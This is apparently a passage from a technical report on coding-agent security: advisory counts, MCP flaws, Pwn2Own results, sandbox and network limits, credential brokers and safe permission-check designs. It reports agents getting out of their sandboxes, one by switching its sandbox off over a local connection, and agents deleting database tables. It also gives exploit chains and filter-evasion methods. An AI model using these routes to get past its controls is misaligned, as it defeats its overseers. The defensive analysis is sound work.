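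Horatau is right about the design, and the repair doesn't depend on why the agents acted as they did. But what the agents did was unusual. Without human direction, they found flaws in the package service, including some that nobody had known about. A less capable agent on the same network would probably have stopped when it found no internet connection. The same weak design therefore becomes more dangerous each time a company puts a stronger model behind it, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

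## How common these flaws are and how severity is judged

Public records contain only reported flaws, so nobody knows what share of agent software has them. The fullest counts come from one heavily examined agent, a search of the CVE database, and a hacking contest, and they are based on different definitions of a flaw.

### 470 advisories for one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, it received 470 security advisories, about six a day. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually its fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw and matches each part to the stages of an attack in which it could play a role.

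| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | First 190 (February) | All 470 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes requests between the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | Receive and send messages on 15 platforms | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
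| Container boundary | Sets up the sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | Add features written by other people | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model's context | Assembles the text the model receives | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other parts | | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

The command policy had the most advisories in the February count but ranked third in April, even though its total had risen by 31. The gateway and the message channels account for 165 of the 280 later advisories (59%). Researchers may have shifted their attention to those parts, so the change in ranking doesn't show that the command policy had improved.

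The number of advisories is also a poor measure of danger. The gateway had 54 critical or high-severity advisories, 45% of its total. The container boundary had a third as many advisories overall, but 41% of them were critical or high-severity. OpenClaw had relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation and passed sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so a bad setting could give the agent access to Docker's management interface and, through it, the host. The repair added 691 lines and removed six.

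### The same decision in many places

Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each call site (a place where one piece of code calls another), with no shared check covering them all.

The message channels are the clearest example. Each platform had its own adapter, and each adapter separately checked whether a sender was on the owner's approved list. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories from February, the adapter relied on a name that senders could change. If an owner had approved `alice` on Nextcloud Talk, any other user could take the display name "alice" and give the agent instructions. Telegram usernames had a similar problem, because a stranger can claim one that someone else has given up.

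OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that matching by name worked, but not that it was safe. For Telegram, the developers fixed the flaw by requiring the permanent account number and reversing the test's expected result. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is plausible, although a mistake in that function would affect every platform at once.

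These cases also show why the number of advisories is an awkward measure of how common these flaws are. Thirteen advisories describe one mistake that developers made repeatedly. Three separate advisories cover ways the command policy misread a command, including the shortened option names that also defeated Claude Code's filter.

### Three flaws that combine into remote control

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, an attacker could combine three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, to run any command on the owner's computer.

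1. The code that sent outgoing messages accepted any gateway address that its caller supplied.
2. A tool available to the agent did the same. If planted text led the agent to name an attacker's server as the gateway, OpenClaw would send its access token to that server while connecting.
3. Anyone with the token could use the gateway to change the list of approved commands. The attacker could add a program to the list, and OpenClaw would then run it with the host's full rights.

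The last step, like the attack on Amp, rewrites the policy instead of evading the permission check. Each part of OpenClaw relied on a restriction that no other part enforced.

The first two flaws are the same mistake in two places, and the paper cites a single advisory for both, so the chain could equally count as two flaws. The attacker must also be able to reach the gateway with the stolen token. Fixing the third flaw alone breaks this chain. Suwansathit and colleagues say such chains resist repairs to single components, but this is true only if another flaw can supply the missing step.

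CVSS normally rates each flaw alone, so its severity scores don't reflect the combined danger. A score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, what rights the attacker must already have, whether a user must act, and how much harm follows. For example, a flaw might be easy to exploit over a network, need no action from a user and give full control of the affected program. Under CVSS version 3.1, that flaw scores 9.8 if the attacker needs no account, 8.8 if an ordinary account is enough, and 7.2 if administrator rights are required. The two main AI Engine flaws fit this pattern, since anyone could exploit one and the other required a subscriber's account.

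OpenClaw's third flaw has a lower score because exploiting it requires a token. But the second flaw supplies that token, so an attacker who starts without one can cause the same harm. Averaging the two scores wouldn't reveal this, because neither reflects the link between the flaws. An analyst can score the flaws as a chain, but only after noticing that they connect. None of the three flaws was rated critical, so a team that repaired only critical flaws would have left them all in place.

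A chain of flaws is harder to exploit than its final step alone, because every step has to work. The combined flaws can therefore deserve a critical rating for the harm they could cause, even if attackers are more likely to get in another way.

### Twenty-four flaws in MCP software

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE database for flaws in Model Context Protocol (MCP) software disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, and removing duplicates and CVE numbers that were only reserved or had been rejected left 108. Of these, 72 did not clearly concern the protocol, because "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and other fields. Eight more mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24 validated vulnerabilities.

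Of the 24 flaws, seven were command injections, five were path traversals and four let attackers run code remotely in other ways. The remaining eight included DNS rebinding, missing access control and a password-like secret written into the code. In 18 of the 24, the software did not validate its input properly.

He, Patel and Wang count 14 of the flaws as critical, seven as high, two as medium and one as low, so 87.5% are critical or high. They suggest that bugs in tool servers do more harm because the servers have broad access to files and databases. Researchers may also be more likely to request a CVE number for a serious flaw. Some of the labels are doubtful. The dataset classes a command injection in Anthropic's Git tool server as critical, but the paper's reference list gives it a score in the 8s, in the "high" band.

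With so few cases, patterns in the data are uncertain. He, Patel and Wang label 8 of the 13 flaws in MCP clients and development kits as command injection or remote code execution, even though they write that flaws in this group tend to involve logins, secrets and web connections rather than the input errors typical of servers. The dataset also can't show a trend over time, because 20 of the 24 records give only the year of disclosure.

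The filter affects the result as much as the search does. Two reviewers rechecked 30 of the discarded records and agreed with the exclusions. But the filter may still have removed some genuine cases, because this dataset has 11 server flaws, while Shi and colleagues' search in the same month found 35 entries about open-source tool servers alone.

### What counted as a flaw at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest that pays for previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Its Berlin event in May 2026 was the first with a category for coding agents, and the targets were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, required each attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, during a common use of the agent. The attack had to run code of the contestant's choice and act outside the agent's sandbox and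 permissions. The agents ran with their default settings, including any default sandbox.

The rules excluded intended features, stored credentials used to avoid a prompt, and tool servers that didn't come with the product, so most of the flaws in the MCP dataset would not have qualified. They also excluded misleading displays, but only those unrelated to permission prompts. A prompt that named the wrong file, as in GhostApproval, could therefore have been part of a valid entry if the attack ended in code execution.

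Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, scheduled eleven attempts on coding agents, and ten of them worked.

| Target | Attempts | Worked with a new flaw | Worked with a known flaw | Failed in the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the results for the second day, Childs lists one of the four Claude Code attempts under Claude Desktop, another Anthropic product.

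All four attacks worked, so the absence of new flaws in Claude Code doesn't show that it resisted attack better. Childs reports that on the first day, successful attacks on Codex and Claude Code each used a flaw that the vendor already knew about but evidently hadn't fixed in the version tested. Childs also reports a case in which a team's flaw overlapped with one from an earlier attempt.

Ten successes in eleven attempts can't be used to estimate how often attackers succeed in general, because contestants chose their targets and prepared their attacks in advance, and the organisers had more applicants than they could accept. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that the flaws in all three products had similar causes. The agents relied on developer tools with too many powers and asked users to accept risks they might be unable to judge. These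 causes fit the earlier evidence on command filters and approval prompts, but the details of the flaws were still confidential.

A second contest, held in Ireland in October, had much the same limits on what counted (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories*, 2026). Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026) reports 98 new flaws, but that total includes flaws in phones, printers and smart-home devices.

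### Counts and their denominators

The table adds counts from earlier sections and one from Rashidi, who cites a study of public reports of agents misusing files.

| Count | Denominator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 470 advisories | One agent, over 75 days | Equal scrutiny of other agents |
| 24 flaws in MCP software | 119 CVE records | The number of MCP programs, and flaws without a CVE |
| 10 working attacks | 11 contest attempts | Attacks that nobody entered |
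| 26 command injections | 16 products with at least one | Products that withstood testing |
| 380 servers without OAuth | 414 audited servers | Local servers, and servers that refused strangers |
| 290 reports of misuse | 13 agent frameworks | Sessions in which nothing went wrong |

None of these gives the chance that a particular agent has a flaw. If a product contains *N* flaws, researchers find a share *f* of them, and a share *r* of those reach a public record, the count will be

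*C* = *N* × *f* × *r*.

Suppose two agents each contain 500 flaws. If researchers find and report 60% of the flaws in a famous agent and 5% in an obscure one, the public counts will be 300 and 25. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling reports, so researchers probably found an unusually high share of its flaws. Its 470 advisories may reflect this attention as much as the quality of its code.

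Adding up the totals could also count the same flaw more than once, since one flaw can have a CVE number, a project advisory and entries in several datasets. The 24 flaws studied by He, Patel and Wang probably overlap with the 53 studied by Shi and colleagues, because both teams relied on CVE records from the same period.

Disclosed flaws are also not necessarily exploited, as the scarce evidence of attacks on tool servers showed. An attack may not even need a flaw in the code. One OpenClaw skill, a set of instructions that users can install, claimed to provide financial data but led the agent to tell users to install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware. OpenClaw's command policy never examined the program because users ran it themselves.

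### Gaps that get no CVE number

Some weaknesses never enter a vulnerability database because they are not bugs in any product. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts on computers that could reach production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary and the deletions were authorised, so the company lost no data and did not treat either case as an incident. But no control would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

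Updating the software would not have closed this gap, because every component could have been working as documented. Salomon and colleagues propose recording such a gap as an "agentic posture vulnerability" if it meets four conditions:

1. The combination of settings and access lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that people expect the agent to do.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
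4. That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a necessary check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for people to oversee the agent properly.

The mandate is close to the assigned permissions *P*, but a reviewer has to work it out from instructions, work tickets and company policy. The agent's effective authority is the part of *U* that working controls don't block. Under the proposal, the record stays open until someone reduces that authority, adds a control or formally accepts the risk. Closing an alert about one deleted table would not be enough, because the agent could still delete others.

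The argument is right that CVE counts leave out some cases. The harness Pi, for example, gives its tools all the user's permissions by design, so a key might be stolen without any flaw in the product. Vendors' decisions also affect which cases get a CVE number. Cursor's GhostApproval flaw received one, while Anthropic rejected the report on Claude Code.

The case for a new category is weaker. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that excessive permissions and poor configuration already cover the causes, and that the boundary with ordinary control failures is partly a matter of judgement. They have not yet tested whether their records help companies close gaps faster. Their one example rests on confidential data and cannot show how common such gaps are. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in companies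 treating these gaps as vulnerabilities. CVE numbers exist so that many organisations can refer to the same flaw in a shared product, and a company can track a gap in its own settings without one.

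## Limits enforced outside the agent's own code

A developer who fixes one flaw in a permission check can't know how many others remain. Limits outside the harness protect against undiscovered flaws by reducing the agent's ambient authority *U*, so an agent that gets past the check can reach little.

Let *S* be the set of actions that an outside limit, such as an operating-system sandbox, lets through. If the permission check fails completely, the forbidden actions open to the agent are

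(*U* ∩ *S*) \ *P*.

Without a sandbox, that set is all of *U* \ *P*. If *S* matched *P* exactly, the set would be empty, and a bug in the check would give the agent no extra access. Real sandboxes let through some actions that the task doesn't need and block some that it does need (*P* \ *S*). Suppose the developer of `shop` sandboxes the agent's commands so that they can read only system programs and `shop`. The saved keys are then safe even if the command filter misreads every command, but a test that needs a file from the developer's home folder will fail.

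### Barriers between a command and the computer

The kernel checks what a program does, regardless of how the command was written. Bash has finished expanding a command by the time a program tries to open a file, so a trick that fools a command filter doesn't affect the kernel's check. The kernel also follows symbolic links as part of opening the file, so an attacker can't change a link between the check and the use.

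The oldest barrier is a separate user account with few rights. If the developer gives that account access only to `shop`, the kernel blocks it from the developer's private files. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that Codex on Windows starts commands under a similar account, named `CodexSandboxOffline`. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's first Windows version instead created an artificial identity that could write only to chosen folders, and restricted each command to that identity's write access.

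Linux offers finer controls. Namespaces can give a single command the same kind of separate view as a container, and the widely used tool bubblewrap builds sandboxes from them. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. Landlock limits which files a process can open, and a process can tighten its own Landlock rules but never loosen them. On macOS, a harness can write a profile of permitted files and connections, which the Seatbelt system applies to a command and everything the command starts.

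All these barriers rely on the host's kernel, which a capable agent may be able to exploit. A user-space kernel, such as the open-source gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so the agent's commands have much less contact with the host's kernel. A small virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own kernel.

| Barrier | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
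|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The developer's private files | Files open to every user, the network and the kernel | Awkward file sharing |
| Linux namespaces | Files, processes and networks outside the sandbox's view | Everything in view, and the kernel | Some tools fail |
| Seccomp | Chosen system calls | Misuse of the permitted calls | An overly strict list breaks programs |
| Landlock | Files outside the permitted folders | Files inside them, and the kernel | A process must restart to gain access |
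| macOS Seatbelt | Files and connections outside the profile | Anything the profile permits, and the kernel | A detailed profile to maintain |
| User-space kernel | Most contact with the host's kernel | Flaws in the user-space kernel, and shared services | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
| Small virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Flaws in the hypervisor, and shared services | Memory, start-up time and a second set of tools |

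A barrier can also weaken another part of the system. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, and iximiuz Labs warned that these may make kernel flaws easier to reach. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from creating them, so Anthropic tells users to add an exception. The exception covers bubblewrap but not the commands it runs.

### Default sandboxes in current agents

Two studies compare what coding agents confine by default. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a July white paper from the security company NCC Group, describes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as of May. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers those three agents and three others.

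| Harness | Sandbox around shell commands | Built-in file tools inside the project | Built-in file tools outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Ask before writing | Ask |
| Codex | On, with a fallback | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse to write |
| Cursor | On, with a fallback | Allow | Allow |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Ask before writing | Refuse |
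| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Off until the user turns it on | Ask before writing | Refuse |
| OpenCode | None | Allow | Ask |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. The two studies differ on some details. Plaskett reports that Cursor's desktop application asks before going outside the workspace, while Zhong and colleagues list its file tools as free to do so. Zhong and colleagues name Landlock as Codex's sandbox on Linux, while Plaskett names bubblewrap. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found Landlock and seccomp in Codex in November 2025, so the difference may reflect a change in Codex.

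A sandbox may confine only part of an agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in file tools, local tool servers and hooks (commands that the harness starts automatically) run outside it. A symbolic-link flaw in the built-in editing tool would therefore remain exploitable with the sandbox on. To confine everything, Anthropic advises running the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime.

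By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing, though users can set it to exit instead. Exiting would better fit Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, but the tool would then sometimes fail to start. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment called WSL2.

All three products that Plaskett examined can let some actions run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also allows a retry outside the sandbox, with no prompt. Users can also list commands that should always run outside. Claude Code decides which commands are exempt from this stronger limit by matching their text against the list, and text matching is the weak point of command filters. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command runs a script from the project, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.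 A strict mode disables the retry, but commands on the exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

### Network limits, including the local computer

An agent that has read a secret does less harm if it can't send the secret anywhere. Codex keeps its agent offline by default, while Claude Code's sandbox lets commands connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic to permitted domains. On Linux, the commands run in a network namespace with no other route out. The `ping` attack on Claude Code would fail there because the address lookup that carried the keys couldn't leave the sandbox.

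Some legitimate programs fail too. Plain `ssh` and most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted host.

Local connections also need limits, because DeepSeek Harness's agent used one to switch off its sandbox. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted domain name that leads only to a local address, including the address where cloud machines collect their credentials. It makes an exception for `localhost`, the usual name for the computer itself. A user might permit `localhost` so that the agent can test a web application. Unless the user also specifies a port (which identifies one service on the computer), the agent can connect to every port there, including that of any unprotected control interface.

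Testing the application in a separate network namespace is safer. Each namespace has its own loopback interface, so the application and its test can communicate there without reaching the developer's other programs.

Some local services, including Docker's powerful management interface, listen on Unix sockets, which are connection points that appear as files and don't use the network. On Linux, Claude Code blocks these sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

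By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list, and that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can give the program somewhere to send stolen data. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* policy for its own staff permits expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

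### Keys the agent can use but not read

Hiding a key from the agent protects the key but also prevents work that needs it. A credential broker avoids this problem by holding the key outside the sandbox and adding it to the agent's requests. NVIDIA recommends this approach, which it calls secret injection, and Claude Code has an optional version of it.

1. The user marks a token as masked and lists the hosts that may receive it.
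2. Claude Code gives the sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the token.
3. The command puts the placeholder in its request and sends the request to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token.

If planted text leads the agent to print the token, the attacker sees only the placeholder. But the proxy has to decrypt requests to make the replacement, so it is another program that must work correctly. The user also has to choose the hosts carefully. If the list is empty, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to any permitted domain, and an attacker might be able to read requests to one of them.

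Masking protects only the keys that the user names. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to mask, so a key that the user forgets usually stays readable. Anthropic's cloud service automatically keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a credential with narrower rights.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If an attacker persuades the agent to delete a project on a permitted host, the broker will attach the key to that request too, making the broker a confused deputy. The key therefore needs narrow rights.

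In *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, the US standards agency NIST warns that the permanent keys agents commonly receive often give access to everything a service offers, work for anyone who obtains them, and end up unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, cover a small set of actions and work with only one service, so that a token found in an old log is of little use. Some systems also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief needs both.

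Even a short-lived token can remain valid after the agent no longer needs it. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws a permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it ends. These limits don't help if the service doesn't enforce them, as when AI Engine 3.4.9 let subscribers use administrators' tools.

### Settings out of the agent's reach

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the files that control Claude Code, even when they are inside the folder the agent may edit. The protected files include its settings, its list of tool servers and shell startup scripts. If a symbolic link replaces a protected settings file, the sandbox also protects the link's target from the next command onwards. No permission rule can exempt these files. The only way to remove the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether, which a project's own settings cannot do.

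Until version 2.1.285, a downloaded project's settings could override a user's ban on commands leaving the sandbox after a failure. The user's ban now takes priority.

The separate sandbox runtime has a further gap on Linux because it lists protected files only once, at launch. If the agent then downloads a second project, that project's files aren't on the list. Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

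Administrators can also limit which access modes developers can choose. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in one of two sandboxed modes, so neither a developer nor an agent can select full access.

### Telling the agent from the user

Giving the agent a separate account also helps investigators distinguish its actions from the user's after an incident, because the operating system can record them under a different name. DeepSeek Harness's log recorded the agent's change as the user's, and companies create the same confusion when they run an agent under an employee's account.

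In a draft NIST concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to extend this idea to whole companies by applying existing identity standards to agents. Systems would distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user who delegated the task. They would also log the agent's actions under its own identity and track where its prompts and data came from. The standards under consideration include OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs.

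The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed" and how to make logs that nobody can alter. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out those from untrusted outsiders, such as a stranger's shopping agent visiting a website.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST offers a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments there. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Companies can use the underlying standards now, but NIST has not yet decided how they should fit together for agents.

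### Which limits stop which flaws

Each cell in the table shows what a limit stops, and a dash means it stops nothing important. The table applies when the faulty program runs inside the sandbox or virtual machine and the host's files and keys stay outside. The table omits logs because they record actions without blocking them.

| Flaw | Sandbox on a shared kernel | Virtual machine | Network limits | Broker and narrow tokens | Protected settings |
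|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misreads a command | Access to outside files | Access to the host | Leaks | Key theft | Lasting policy changes |
| Check approves the wrong file | Access to outside files | Access to the host | – | Key theft | Lasting policy changes |
| Agent edits its settings | – | Access to the host | – | Key theft | The whole attack |
| Agent calls the control interface | – | Access to the host | The whole attack | The whole attack, if the interface requires a secret | – |
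| Harness mislabels text | Access to outside files | Access to the host | Leaks | Key theft | Installing a subagent |
| Library runs data as code | Access to outside files | Access to the host | Leaks | Key theft | Lasting policy changes |
| Tool server ignores who is asking | – | – | Strangers' requests | Actions beyond the caller's rights | – |
| Kernel flaw | – | Access to the physical server | Leaks | Key theft | – |
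| Shared service has a flaw | – | – | Access to further networks | Wider use of stolen keys | – |

A virtual machine helps against most of these flaws, but not against a tool server elsewhere that gives every caller administrator rights. Misread commands and injected code need several limits together, because either one lets the agent attempt almost anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such a combination can serve as a permission check, with the proxies and gateways each covering part of the system, as long as every security-relevant action passes through one of them.

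The table is based on how the flaws work because, as Rashidi found, researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on the same tasks. None of the isolation papers in Rashidi's survey repeated its tests with the kinds of bypass that defeated real denylists.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package service (last row of the table). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new requirements for more isolated sandboxes in OpenAI's research systems. They apply to any program that runs code written by a model, and to software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output, which would include a video decoder such as the one in vLLM.

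OpenAI also rebuilt its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are rights an account holds all the time.

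OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the new boundaries. These tests could reveal a gap soon after a change introduces it, but they can't show that no gaps remain. OpenAI has not published results that would let outsiders judge the new controls.

OpenAI reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and in late August some were still waiting to move to environments that met the new requirements.

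### Unrestricted access or constant approval

Many developers object that an agent confined this tightly can't do its job. InfoQ reports that OpenAI decided against running Codex on Windows in a disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex needs direct access to the developer's own tools and projects. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to run it outside.

Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. They comprise 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. In 41 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit because it blocked tests, builds or access to graphics processors, or failed to protect files inside its boundary. Repeated offers to rerun blocked commands without the sandbox pushed users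 to turn it off.

In 77 of the same reports, the harness restricted its built-in file tools, but the agent could perform the restricted actions through a shell command. Only 21 involved prompt injection, so most of the misuse needed no attacker. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, 42% reached beyond the project, where a well-fitted sandbox could have helped. The rest stayed inside the project, where the agent normally needs to write. These figures cover only incidents that people chose to report. An AI agent did much of the initial labelling, which the researchers then reviewed.

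Zhong and colleagues argue that current harnesses leave users with two bad choices: answer hundreds of approval prompts in a session or let the agent run unchecked. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 of the reports.

YoloFS is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete files freely, inspect what each command changed, and return to an earlier state. YoloFS interrupts the user only when a command tries to open a sensitive file, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

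The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS kept the changes in the other three away from the real files until the user could review them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed fewer answers from the user. YoloFS doesn't cover network requests or changes to a remote database, and because it runs inside the Linux kernel, a kernel flaw could defeat it.

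Slower performance is a weaker objection. *IsolateGPT* (2024) separates an assistant's third-party applications so they can communicate only through controlled interfaces. It reports an overhead of 30% for 75.73% of the queries tested, though Rashidi gives the overhead as under 30%. With a 30% overhead, a ten-second answer would take 13 seconds. The overhead grew with the number of applications involved. The prototype was not optimised for speed, but the test granted every permission automatically, so it left out the time a person would spend answering prompts.

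Waiting for approval also slows an agent down. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox gives an agent more freedom, because the harness can let it run commands inside the boundary without asking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the product, but the YoloFS results support the same point.

The objection is strongest when a developer works beside the agent on a personal computer with tools and settings that the next task may need. A file sandbox with a limited way out suits that work better than a virtual machine. For unattended jobs, the developer can install the needed tools in a virtual machine beforehand, and nobody is there to answer prompts anyway. Anthropic says its shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

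## Building permission checks that hold

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach after a permission check has failed. It doesn't help with a remote tool server that gives every caller an administrator's rights, and many developers run their agents with a loose sandbox or none. Developers therefore also need to fix the bugs in the checks. The most reliable way is to build the software so that a whole class of mistake can't occur, because a developer who fixes how a check reads one command still has to find the others it misreads.

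### Safe constructions

Many of these flaws arise because one program checks a piece of text and another interprets it differently. The first four constructions in the table avoid this by removing the second interpretation or by having the program that acts on the text also check it.

| Flaw | Safe construction | What still needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misreads a command | Start the program directly, with separate arguments and no shell | What the program and its options can do |
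| Check approves the wrong file | Have the kernel open the file beneath a permitted folder | Secrets and hard links inside the folder |
| Value becomes part of a query | Send the query and its values separately | Names of tables and columns |
| Stored data becomes an object | Use a plain format such as JSON and copy only the expected fields | Whether each value makes sense |
| Server ignores who is asking | Look up the caller's rights on every request, for the exact target | Whether the recorded rights are correct |
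| Developer overlooks a case | Refuse whatever no rule allows | Rules that allow too much |

Without a shell, variables and nested commands remain plain text, but a program may still read a value as an option. If a search tool passes a model's search term straight to `grep`, the term `--version` makes `grep` print its version number instead of searching. Many programs treat everything after a bare `--` as ordinary values, so the tool should put `--` before the term.

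Parameterised queries have a similar gap, because a placeholder can stand only for a value. If an agent may choose which column to sort by, the tool has to check the column's name against a fixed list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes parameterised queries as an established way to separate instructions from data. Language models have no equivalent, so the tool has to separate the two after the model has chosen the value.

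Reviewers can find many unsafe constructions with a simple text search. Wang and colleagues give Python's `eval`, `exec` and `os.system` as examples of functions that tool servers call with unchecked input.

### A file check before and after repair

This pseudocode shows a tool that should read only files in `/work/shop`. The function `normalise` resolves `.` and `..` but doesn't follow links.

```
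function read_file(path):
    full = normalise(path)
    if not full.starts_with("/work/shop"):
        refuse
    return open(full).read()
```

Like the earlier checks, this one approves `/work/shop-payroll/salaries.csv` and symbolic links that lead out of `shop`. Another process could also replace the file between the check and the call to `open`.

```
shop = open_folder("/work/shop")     # once, at start-up

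function read_file(path):            # path is relative to shop
    file = kernel_open(path, beneath = shop)
    if file is an error:
        refuse
    return file.read()
```

The repaired version has the kernel check the path instead of comparing text. The kernel follows the path one step at a time and refuses if any step leads out of `shop`, so there is no gap between check and use. Linux offers this through the system call `openat2` with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. Any error leads to a refusal, whereas the error handler in Anthropic's Filesystem server turned a refusal into an approval.

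A hard link can still expose a file outside `shop`. It is a second name for the same file, so if someone has created one inside `shop`, the kernel accepts the path.

### One check for every tool

Suppose a harness has 35 tools, each with its own permission check, and its developers get each check right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 35 are right is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

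A single shared check written with the same care would be right 98% of the time. This comparison overstates the shared check's advantage, because a shared check has to handle more cases and its mistakes affect every tool. But developers have only one piece of code to test, and one fix protects all 35 tools. In OpenClaw, by contrast, 13 separate advisories described the same mistake in different message channels.

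A shared check helps only if no tool can run without it. The dispatcher should therefore be the only code that can start a tool, and it should refuse to run any tool that has no rule. A developer who forgets to write a rule will then notice during testing, when the new tool doesn't work.

The check also has to account for what each call would do. When a call changes a user's role, the check has to consider the target account as well as the caller's role, which the WordPress plugin AI Engine failed to do. Each tool therefore has to declare which resource a call affects and how.

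Rashidi describes a system called FORGE that enforces its rules through a reference monitor based on aspect-oriented programming. This technique attaches one piece of code to many points in a program without anyone editing each point by hand. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then statements. A Datalog-style rule for the developer's project might read:

```
may_read(File) if inside(File, shop) and not secret(File)
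```

The order of Datalog rules doesn't affect the result, which makes them easier to review than a long series of checks in ordinary code. But the result also depends on the facts the rules are given. If the code that decides whether a file is `inside` the folder compares paths as text, a correct rule will still expose the payroll. Rashidi calls FORGE the most formal of the access-control systems in the survey but gives no test results for it.

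### Policies that follow information and time

A list of permitted tools can't express a rule such as "do not unlock the door if the instruction came from a stranger's message". *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that can express such rules. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that central rules apply whatever the agent decides.

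1. Before the agent runs, developers label every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private.
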